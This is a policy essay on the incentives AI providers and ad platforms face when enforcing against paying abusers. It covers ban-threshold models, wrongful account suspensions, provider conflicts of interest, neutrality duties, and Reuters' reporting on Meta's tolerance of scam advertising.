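Defenders of the argument can reply that abusers can cost a provider much more than unpaid bills. Anthropic told investors that it would suffer if bad actors used its models to cause damage or if its safeguards failed to stop them, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It also courts business customers by emphasising safety, and a few customers and distribution channels provide much of its revenue. Losing one of them after a scandal could cost Anthropic more than thousands of abusers pay.

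Anthropic also mentions the risk of losing key staff in its filing. One of its researchers resigned, warning that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* The researcher was protesting AI's threat to humanity, so the resignation is only indirect evidence that employees would leave over lenient treatment of fraudsters.

Reputation affects the ban threshold more when somebody is more likely to trace the harm to the provider. Suppose the earlier fraudster, who brings in a $2,000 margin and costs $1,000 in staff time, would also cost the provider $500,000 in other business if the public learned which model the fraudster used. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure, the expected loss is $500, and the provider still profits from keeping a known fraudster. With a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is $5,000, and the provider bans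 anyone with more than a one in three chance of being an abuser. The chance of exposure would have to reach about 1 in 29 before the provider adopted the 11 per cent threshold that was right for everyone in the earlier example.

Concern for reputation therefore gives a provider little reason to act against small frauds that nobody traces. A provider's own threat reports may make exposure more likely, but the provider chooses which cases to publish.

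A stock listing increases the number of people who watch a company for trouble. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq, where investors could respond to a scandal by selling them. Investors would have limited power to change the management, because Anthropic's founders will hold a share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. This arrangement could protect strict enforcement from shareholders who want more revenue, but it also weakens the discipline that a listing is supposed to bring.

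A company's disclosures to investors also cover only some of the risks it creates. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A fraud that ruins a family but never affects Anthropic's business would not be a material risk to its shareholders.

Even a provider that investigators caught could not pay in full for the largest harms. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a disaster cost more than the provider owns, the provider would bear only part of the loss, like Lichtman and Posner's delivery driver, who has too little money to pay for an accident.

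Reputational damage can also spread to companies that did nothing wrong. Ortutay reported Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry. Each provider therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be strict, and may share threat information with them to help. But a provider pays the full cost of its own enforcement while its rivals share the benefit, so it has less reason to spend money on enforcement than the industry as a whole would have.

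## The view that pressure on providers causes wrongful bans

A third group of observers worries mainly about honest customers. A provider that wrongly bans a small company loses one customer's payments, while the company may lose its whole business. If regulators, courts and newspapers punish a provider for the abusers it misses and nobody punishes it for wrongful bans, it will protect itself by banning anyone who looks risky. On this view, outside pressure mostly harms customers who are small, unusual or politically awkward.

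In the threshold model, the error can be large. Suppose the honest customer in the earlier example is a start-up whose only product runs on the provider's model, and a ban would cost it $200,000. That loss raises the right threshold from 11 per cent to about 80 per cent. But the start-up bears the loss, so the provider's own threshold stays at 18 per cent if the provider bears 20 per cent of the third-party harm, and at 4 per cent if it bears all of it.

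Small customers get even less benefit of the doubt. If the margin is only $100 and the possible harm is the same, a provider that bears 20 per cent of the harm gains by banning anyone who is more than 1 per cent likely to be an abuser. Unusual customers are at risk for a different reason, because their honest work resembles abuse. A security researcher who takes malicious software apart sends many of the same requests as the person who wrote it.

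Politically awkward customers can cost a provider money without breaking any rule. Suppose a provider earns a $2,000 margin from serving a lawful gun shop, but the resulting complaints and hostile publicity cost it $3,000. The provider then gains by dropping the shop, even if the provider is certain the shop has done nothing wrong.

### Operation Choke Point

Banks faced this kind of pressure long before AI providers did. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Department lawyers sent more than 50 subpoenas. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a claim that it had ignored signs of fraud, and two more banks settled in 2015.

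Critics said the operation also scared banks away from lawful businesses, especially payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high interest. They pointed to a 2011 list of examples of merchants associated with high-risk activity, published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks. The list included sellers of guns and ammunition alongside Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew it in July 2014.

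The official inquiries disagreed. In May 2014 the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee concluded that the Justice Department had set out to choke off legal businesses the administration disliked. In July 2015 the department's Office of Professional Responsibility reported that the department's lawyers had committed no misconduct and not improperly targeted lawful payday lenders. Two months later the FDIC's inspector general called the FDIC's part in the operation inconsequential, but found that the agency's published examples had led some bankers to believe it discouraged doing business with certain trades, especially payday lending.

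The Justice Department told Congress in August 2017 that the operation was over and had been misguided. In May 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders and acknowledged that some of its employees had not followed its policies when dealing with the lenders.

These findings can be reconciled, because a bank can drop a lawful lender even if no official wants it to. If a bank earns only a few thousand dollars a year from an account and fears a subpoena, closing the account is cheaper than keeping it. Operation Choke Point also reached banks that had helped real frauds, so it is better evidence that pressure has side effects than that pressure achieves nothing.

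### The removal of adult games in 2025

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop processing payments for online stores that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Within days Valve, which runs the game store Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them, and it removed many adult games. The smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them, and said it had to act too quickly to warn their creators. About a week later it began to restore the free ones, but the paid ones stayed hidden while it looked for a payment company that would handle them.

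Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to deal with Valve directly, and that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Both statements can be true, because a card network can write a vague rule, a processor can read it cautiously, and a store can remove more than the processor asked for. A creator who wants to appeal then has no obvious company to appeal to.

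AI models often reach their users through a similar chain. A developer who uses a model through a cloud marketplace or gateway and loses access may not know which company made the decision or whose rule it applied.

### Mistaken suspensions by AI providers

AI providers have also made serious mistakes, although the known cases show little sign of outside pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic closed more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, which stopped much of its staff's work for about 15 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email did not name the rule Belo had supposedly broken, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic restored the accounts after a Belo executive's complaint spread on social media. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated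 system.

OpenAI admitted on its status page that a fault had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and said that it had restored them, but did not say how many there were. A reply in the thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* on OpenAI's forum called this a "mass suspension event" in the middle of 2026 and told a user who was still locked out that OpenAI might have processed their appeal before it fixed the fault.

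Security-related work has also reportedly led to bans. According to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse" after the researcher had done some reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions). OpenAI apologised and restored the account eleven days later. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter described losing an account after pasting in the résumés of people who test companies' defences by attacking them. The recruiter's story is unconfirmed, but an automated system could easily make such a mistake.

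Other complaints are harder to judge. In early November 2026, many OpenAI customers reported losing their accounts without warning, including some who paid $200 a month. Most of those complaining had shared accounts, resold access or subscribed through countries where prices are lower, according to another Chinese report, 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). Some said they had followed the rules and that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to banned accounts. OpenAI's support staff told them how to appeal but did not explain the closures. Days earlier, OpenAI had limited how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, so the closures may have been a response to lost revenue more than to harm to outsiders.

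The clearest hint of a political cause comes from complaints by Russian citizens. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes users who lost access to Claude immediately after proving their identity with a Russian passport. One said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia, and its published policy restricts countries and regions without mentioning citizenship. A provider worried about sanctions or export controls might treat a passport as a convenient sign of location. The reason remains unknown, because Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them, and some people with Chinese passports passed the same check.

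Belo recovered its accounts within a day of a public complaint that thousands of people saw. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the publicity had helped, but it found many other users who said they had been filling in the same form for months. If publicity speeds up reviews, customers with no audience are the most likely to stay wrongly banned, and journalists are also the least likely to hear about their cases.

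### Providers that compete with their customers

A provider can also have a reason to cut off or slow down a legitimate customer whose product threatens its own. Providers increasingly sell applications that compete with the ones their customers build. Anthropic, for example, sells models to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own tool, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026) calls this kind of competition an inherent conflict of interest.

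A provider that wants a customer's market may welcome any evidence against that customer. The revenue conflict has the opposite effect, because a provider that wants a fraudster's money requires too much evidence before banning them.

The best-documented case involves Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Claude. In May 2025, newspapers reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to Claude models within five days (Ramzanali and Rajan, *AI Neutrality*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was giving its limited capacity to lasting partnerships. Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase.

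Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

None of these cases shows a provider using a safety rule as a pretext. Anthropic gave commercial reasons for dropping Windsurf, and its terms openly forbid customers from using Claude to build "a competing product or service". That wording could cover almost any application Anthropic decides to make. Brookings says all the major providers can disconnect competing applications, but the OpenAI and Google terms it quotes forbid only developing competing models.

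A company with such a broad right to refuse competitors has little need for a pretext. If a law took that right away, the company would be more tempted to use safety rules as one. It could say that a rival's application allowed phishing or that the application's traffic looked like distillation, and an outsider would have trouble checking either claim.

The motive for a suspension can be hard to identify. In April 2026, Anthropic locked out Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, who by then worked for OpenAI. *Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Creator From Claude. Then Reinstate Him* (2026) reports that he got his account back within hours, after his post about it went viral, and that an Anthropic engineer denied that the company had ever banned anyone for using OpenClaw. Some people suspected retaliation because Anthropic had recently stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions, but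 an automated system reacting to unusual traffic would explain the suspension equally well.

### Neutrality duties

Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in January 2026, propose a neutrality duty for AI providers. It would bar a provider from discriminating unreasonably between customers in similar positions, whether by refusing access, charging more, slowing replies or giving worse service. The provider's own applications would count as customers. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as the offer was open to all on reasonable terms. Similar duties have applied to telephone networks and, at times, to broadband companies, and English courts imposed one on innkeepers as early as the fourteenth century.

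The proposal has exceptions for unlawful activity, AI work by hostile countries, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks, so a provider could still ban a phishing gang. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have protected Windsurf.

Anthropic could have disputed that by arguing that a company about to join its main competitor was not in a similar position to other customers. Much would depend on how a court interpreted "similar position". To test whether a safety reason was a pretext, a court could ask whether the provider had enforced the same rule against customers who did not compete with it. If ten coding tools produced similar traffic and the provider suspended only the one taking its customers, the safety explanation would be hard to believe.

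The exceptions also make the duty harder to enforce. If a provider can invoke them on its word alone, the duty protects nobody. Requiring the provider to prove its suspicions in court would make dropping an abuser more expensive, and would most benefit abusers who can afford lawyers. A regulator that could examine the evidence in private would reduce both problems.

Brookings supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination but doubts that Congress will pass one. It says existing US antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with its competitors, and points out that a customer who loses one model can usually switch to another. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held almost 90 per cent of the business market at the end of 2025, and all three were moving into applications. Switching is also slow for a company that has built its daily work around one provider's product, as Belo had.

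A neutrality duty would not have helped Belo, because nobody has suggested that Anthropic treated Belo worse than similar companies. A provider can apply a faulty detector equally to all its customers and still ban some of them wrongly.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Supporters of stricter enforcement reply that a provider can protect honest customers without tolerating more abuse. It can tell them what it suspects, let them respond, and correct its mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

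The provider in the earlier example has 1,000 abusers among its 100,000 accounts. With a 50 per cent threshold, it bans 850 abusers and 150 honest customers. Suppose all 150 honest customers appeal and the provider restores 120 of them. Half of the banned abusers also appeal, and 5 per cent of those, about 21, persuade the provider to restore their accounts.

| Policy | Wrongful bans | Abusers left in place |
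|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold, no appeals | 150 | 150 |
| 50% threshold, with appeals | 30 | 171 |
| 90% threshold, no appeals | 30 | 400 |

Appeals and the higher threshold protect the same number of honest customers, but the higher threshold leaves more than twice as many abusers in place. Appeals have this advantage only if they produce new evidence. A reviewer who looks at the same faulty signal as the detector will usually repeat its mistake, which may have happened to the OpenAI customers who appealed before the company fixed its error. Customers also need to know what they are accused of. The recruiter could easily have explained the résumés, but only if OpenAI had said they were the problem.

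OpenAI, AWS and Google send some customers warnings and questions before cutting them off, but this provides only part of that protection. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, customers can dispute a warning by email, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. Anthropic sets no deadline for answering and does not promise detailed reasons. It lets banned users log in to export their data, with some restrictions, which reduces the damage from a mistaken ban and does little to help an abuser.

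Business customers carry most of the risk of a wrongful ban. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make a customer responsible for all activity under its account, so one employee or user can endanger everyone's access. The terms also exclude any liability for a customer's losses from a suspension, according to an excerpt in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

If the provider had to pay an honest customer compensation of *L* for a wrongful ban, banning would be profitable only when *p* was greater than (*m* + *L*)/(*sH* + *K* + *L*). This is the right threshold when the provider bears all the third-party harm and *L* equals the customer's whole loss, *v*. But compensation alone can make a provider too lenient. In the original example, where an honest customer would lose $4,000, a provider that bore only 20 per cent of the third-party harm would raise its threshold from 18 to 40 per cent, although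 the right threshold is 11 per cent.

Advance notice works badly against fast-moving fraud. A fraudster who takes $50,000 a month from victims would take nearly $12,000 more during a seven-day warning period, and could use the time to open new accounts. In such cases a provider has to suspend the account first and hear the customer afterwards, so honest customers depend on a fast review for protection. A detailed explanation can also help an abuser avoid detection next time. Telling a customer that the problem was "suspected phishing" reveals much less than naming the phrase or payment card that led to the suspension.

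Abusers can also flood the appeals system. The proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts could have used an AI model to write a plausible appeal for each one. At ten minutes per appeal, reading them would take more than 3,300 hours, and honest customers would be waiting in the same queue. A provider could require people to prove their identity before appealing, which would reduce their privacy, or it could review appeals from established businesses first. The second option would have helped Belo, but small and unusual customers would wait longest.

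## Whether companies keep abusers who pay: evidence from online advertising

AI providers disclose little about how a customer's spending affects their decisions on abuse. Meta faces similar decisions about its advertisers, and some of its internal records have become public. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described documents that Meta's staff had written over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes gave the two reporters an award and republished their work.

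Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. The category included ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them a day.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 per cent figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true share was lower because many of the ads were legitimate, but he declined to give a new figure. Even if half were legitimate, the rest would have brought in $8 billion.

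### Higher prices for suspected fraudsters

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95 per cent probability of fraud. In the simplest version of the threshold model, this policy is right only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster in place. That ratio is hard to defend because, although a ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook, a scam that reaches millions of people can take the savings of many families. A better defence is that automated bans should require stronger evidence than bans by human reviewers, and that Meta had a milder measure for advertisers below the threshold.

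In 2024, Meta began charging suspected scammers more to advertise. Businesses compete for Meta's advertising space in automated auctions. Before each auction, Meta's systems estimate the chance that a bidder is a fraudster. A likely scammer who falls below the threshold for a ban must pay more to win, through a "penalty bid". Suppose an honest shop offers $10 for a space and the penalty means a suspect must offer at least $15. If the suspect drops out, Meta sells the space to the shop for $10 and shows one fewer scam. If the suspect pays $15, Meta earns $5 more than the shop would have paid, and none of it goes to the people the ad defrauds.

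Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. According to him, tests in the following months showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, the policy cost Meta money, which is evidence that it wasn't simply a way to profit from fraud. But a higher price does least to stop the most lucrative scams, because their operators can afford it. It also means Meta loses more revenue if it later bans a suspect. Hua and Spier identified this danger in platforms that can charge wrongdoers more instead of blocking them.

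### Tolerance for large advertisers

Meta blocked a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after at least eight flags, according to a 2024 document. Some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. This difference comes close to a written rule that tolerates more abuse from customers who bring in more revenue. Such a rule would be strong evidence that revenue weakens enforcement.

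One innocent explanation is that a large advertiser runs more ads and so has more chances to break a rule. Five hundred violations among 100,000 ads is a rate of 0.5 per cent, while eight among 100 is 8 per cent. A company that wanted to treat both advertisers fairly would compare the rates. Reuters did not quote a specific reply from Meta about the strikes.

The innocent explanation does not fit the case of Beijing Tengze Technology well. Tengze was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging Tengze more. Meta said it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. Reporters who went to the town where Tengze had registered its headquarters found that the address did not exist.

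As expected under the revenue argument, Meta did more to police scams that threatened its own business. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because impersonation risked upsetting advertisers and public figures.

Income from scammers can't explain all of Meta's failures, though. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them. Meta had no advertising income from these messages to protect. The cost of reviewing the reports is a more likely reason, since Meta was laying off staff at the time. Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

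Meta's rules also left gaps. Police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke its policies. The others, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted questionable advertisers to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious and explained that the limit covered honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake as well as scams.

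Meta's limit on lost revenue counted a dollar from a fraudster the same as a dollar from an honest shop, so it protected both. A company worried only about honest advertisers could instead have limited the number it wrongly blocked.

Stone said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's longer-term targets give him some support, because they called for a much bigger reduction than 0.15 per cent. After a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025.

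The limit and the target can still be consistent, because when Meta removes a scam ad it sells the space to the next bidder and loses only the difference between the two bids. The target for 2027 was 5.8 per cent of revenue, which would still be more than $11 billion a year at the $201 billion Meta (2026) reported for 2025.

### Fines compared with revenue

Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. But according to a November 2024 document, it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those that falsely claimed to represent a well-known brand or person.

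The comparison holds for profit as well as revenue. Meta's operating profit in 2024 was about 42 per cent of its revenue, and at that margin it would have made a profit of about $1.5 billion from six months of these ads.

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than the company gains by breaking the rule. It also matters whether the fine rises with the scale of the offence. If Meta expected to pay $1 billion whether it showed 15 billion scam ads a day or 10 billion, removing the extra 5 billion would save it nothing in fines.

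Reuters reported that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, and to focus on the countries where they expected it soonest. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every scam ad it ran from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to check its advertisers' identities before the deadline. The threat changed Meta's conduct even though Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

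Meta may also have underestimated what courts and governments elsewhere could make it pay. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had harmed children (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history*). Two months later a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). Neither case concerned scams, but a company that had seen these sums would have less reason to treat $1 billion as the most it could lose.

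### Advertisers in China

The Chinese government blocks its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion on advertising with Meta in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta set up a team to fight this abuse, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9 per cent. Meta then asked the team to pause, following what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". It disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16 per cent.

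Stone said Meta had always intended the team to be temporary. He also said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

The fall shows that Meta could halve these ads when it tried, so the original 19 per cent was not simply due to fraudsters evading detection. It is less certain how much of the later rise came from closing the team, because Meta also let in new agencies and fraudsters may have found new methods. The new agencies probably explain only a little of the early rise. They were bringing in $240 million a year, and the half that came from ads that broke the rules was less than 1 per cent of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta stopped admitting new agencies again in late 2024.

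Most of Meta's Chinese sales go through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of about 10 per cent and can let smaller agencies use their accounts. Like resellers of AI models, the large agencies can hide the final customer. Meta also gives them special protection. When its automated systems flag one of their ads, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen. This protects honest advertisers from mistakes, but Meta's staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

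In May 2025, Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese accounts that had spent $28 million in a month on ads that broke Meta's rules. More than three-quarters of that spending came from accounts with the special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled those accounts, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth only $2.8 million a month and first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. The exchange is still the most direct evidence of motive in the documents, because an employee gave lost revenue as the reason for not enforcing the rules.

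### Checking advertisers' identities

Anyone can open an advertising account with Meta by giving an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta does not check these details, a fraudster it has banned can return under another name. Universal advertiser verification would require every advertiser to pass an identity check. Google said in 2020 that it would phase this in, and in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers.

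Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to introduce. It could also lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified, which would have been about $7.9 billion in 2024. Staff thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. The company chose a "reactive only" approach, under which it would verify every advertiser only where the law required it.

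Taiwan and Singapore require advertiser verification. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads there by up to 29 per cent. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls over the past year in two kinds of scam, 96 per cent for investment scams and 94 per cent for impersonation. Verification probably explains only part of these falls, because Taiwan had also begun to scan ads with its own AI system and opened a portal where citizens could report fraud. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside other measures.

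Verifying advertisers in one country also moved some of the harm to others. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser from reaching people in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and staff recognised that the harm would move too. A fall of 29 per cent in one market therefore overstates the worldwide benefit. Staff concluded that only global verification could solve the problem, but it would also stop Meta from recovering the revenue in other countries.

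Meta has since extended its checks on advertisers. According to PPC Land (2026), verified advertisers supplied 55 per cent of its advertising revenue in 2024 and about 70 per cent by late 2025, and in March 2026 Meta set a target of 90 per cent by the end of the year. EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* reported that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as small family firms. Meta set the target a few months after the Reuters reports, and bad publicity may have encouraged it to do so, although the verified share was already rising.

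### Making scam ads harder for regulators to find

Meta keeps a searchable public database of its ads, called the Ad Library. The company realised that Japanese regulators were searching it as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Staff identified the search words and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scams that appeared. They described their aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

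Staff soon went days without finding any scam ads in these searches. Japan did not introduce the universal verification that Meta had feared, but its reasons are unknown. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the database. Users benefited from those removals, but the searches were no longer a fair sample once Meta's staff had cleaned up the results. If searches for the words on Meta's list returned 5 per cent of all scam ads, deleting those ads would leave the other 95 per cent in place, but a regulator searching for the same words would find none.

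### Google's pharmacy advertisements

The evidence is firmer in an older case because Google accepted responsibility. In 2011, it agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise prescription drugs to Americans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. Google had known since 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to the United States was generally illegal. It blocked pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but kept accepting ads from Canadian ones, and until 2009 it helped some of them improve their ads and websites.

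In 2009, after learning of the government's investigation, Google began to require certification from a scheme that inspected pharmacies and did not accept Canadian ones. Google told the news agency AFP that "it's obvious with hindsight that we shouldn't have allowed" the ads, as quoted in *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011). The case is only partly comparable to scam advertising, since many buyers wanted the drugs and received them.

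The penalty was better designed to deter than a fixed fine. It covered all of Google's revenue from the pharmacies' ads plus all the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so it exceeded Google's gain and would have increased with the size of the trade. But the authorities found out partly by luck. A man who had fled to Mexico during an unrelated fraud investigation advertised illegal drugs through Google, and told investigators about it after his capture. A company that thinks it has only a one in five chance of getting caught will be deterred only if the penalty is more than five times its gain.

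### Lawsuits and legislation

Peter Neronha, the federal prosecutor in Rhode Island at the time of the Google case, is now the state's attorney general. In October 2026 he made Rhode Island the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. His complaint alleges that Meta knowingly profited from fraud and helped advertisers design their ads and choose whom to target (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

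The lawsuits provide little independent support for the Reuters reports because they rely on those reports. Santa Clara County in California based its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) on public documents, and the complaint quotes Reuters' paraphrase about fines as if it were Meta's own conclusion. In a December 2025 suit, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) described the $16 billion as projected profits from scams, although Reuters had reported it as revenue from scams and banned goods together. Stone said the documents that Reuters saw "present a selective view". If the plaintiffs obtain Meta's records through these cases, the records could show what was missing from those documents.

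Victims' own lawsuits against Meta have gone badly so far. In June and July 2026, federal judges dismissed at least four suits over scam ads. Two of the suits concerned investment schemes that cost victims nearly $30 million, and the judge ruled that federal securities law barred the victims' state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

Meta has also relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users publish. It used this defence against a suit over fake investment ads that showed the faces of real financial advisers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). When the defence succeeds, the victims bear the losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, argues that the law does not protect Meta so broadly (MediaPost, 2026, *Consumer Federation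 Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*).

In February 2026, Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced the *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act*, or SCAM Act, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require platforms to verify their advertisers and take reasonable steps against fraudulent ads they are paid to show, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act (SCAM Act) was introduced to Senate*. The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that the bill avoids a direct conflict with Section 230 by regulating the sale of ads rather than what users say.

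### Differences between advertising and AI models

The victims of scam ads on Meta are its own users, which gives Meta a reason to act that AI providers often lack. If users lose trust in its ads, they may stop clicking, and honest advertisers will pay less. If this incentive was too weak to make Meta act, an AI provider that lacks it needs some other reason to be strict.

But an AI provider may have much less money at stake. Meta thought up to a tenth of its revenue came from prohibited ads. A provider that earned 0.1 per cent of its revenue from abusers could remove them all without investors noticing.

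The two businesses also have different costs. Showing one more ad costs Meta almost nothing, while an AI provider pays for computing every time a customer uses its model. Suppose a fraudster spends $10,000 with each company, and computing costs the AI provider 60 per cent of what it charges. Meta keeps nearly all of the $10,000, and the AI provider keeps $4,000.

The AI provider could still lose more than Meta from a ban. If Meta removes the fraudster's ads, the next bidders might pay $9,000 for the same space, so Meta loses only about $1,000. An AI provider with idle computers loses the whole $4,000. If its computers are fully booked and other customers are waiting, it can sell the same computing power to those customers and lose almost nothing. Providers therefore lose less money by banning abusers when computing power is scarce, and they may be more tempted to keep abusers who pay as new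 data centres relieve the shortage.

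## What AI companies did when enforcement cost them sales

There is less public evidence on AI providers than on Meta. It consists mostly of decisions that the companies announced or outsiders revealed, and the companies rarely say how much money was involved. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it twice acknowledged that a stricter rule could cost it business.

### The ban on Chinese-owned companies

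Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic then stopped serving any company more than half owned by firms based in China or another region it does not support. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), Anthropic's leaders wanted to curb the Chinese government's ability to use the technology for military and intelligence purposes. An executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

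If that meant $200 million to $300 million a year, it was 4 to 7 per cent of the $4.6 billion Anthropic took in during 2025. Meta allowed its vetting team to give up no more than 0.15 per cent of revenue. The comparison is rough, since Meta's limit applied to one team for six months, but Anthropic accepted a much larger loss in proportion to its size. Anthropic's rapid growth made the loss easier to bear. By the third quarter of 2026, it was taking in $300 million in less than two days.

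Anthropic had a commercial reason to want the rule, since some of the excluded companies could use distillation to build rival models. The company does not seem to have been responding to a scandal or a regulator's order. Chinese laboratories later reached Claude through resellers anyway, so Anthropic may have kept some income from companies that evaded the rule while losing the income from those that obeyed it.

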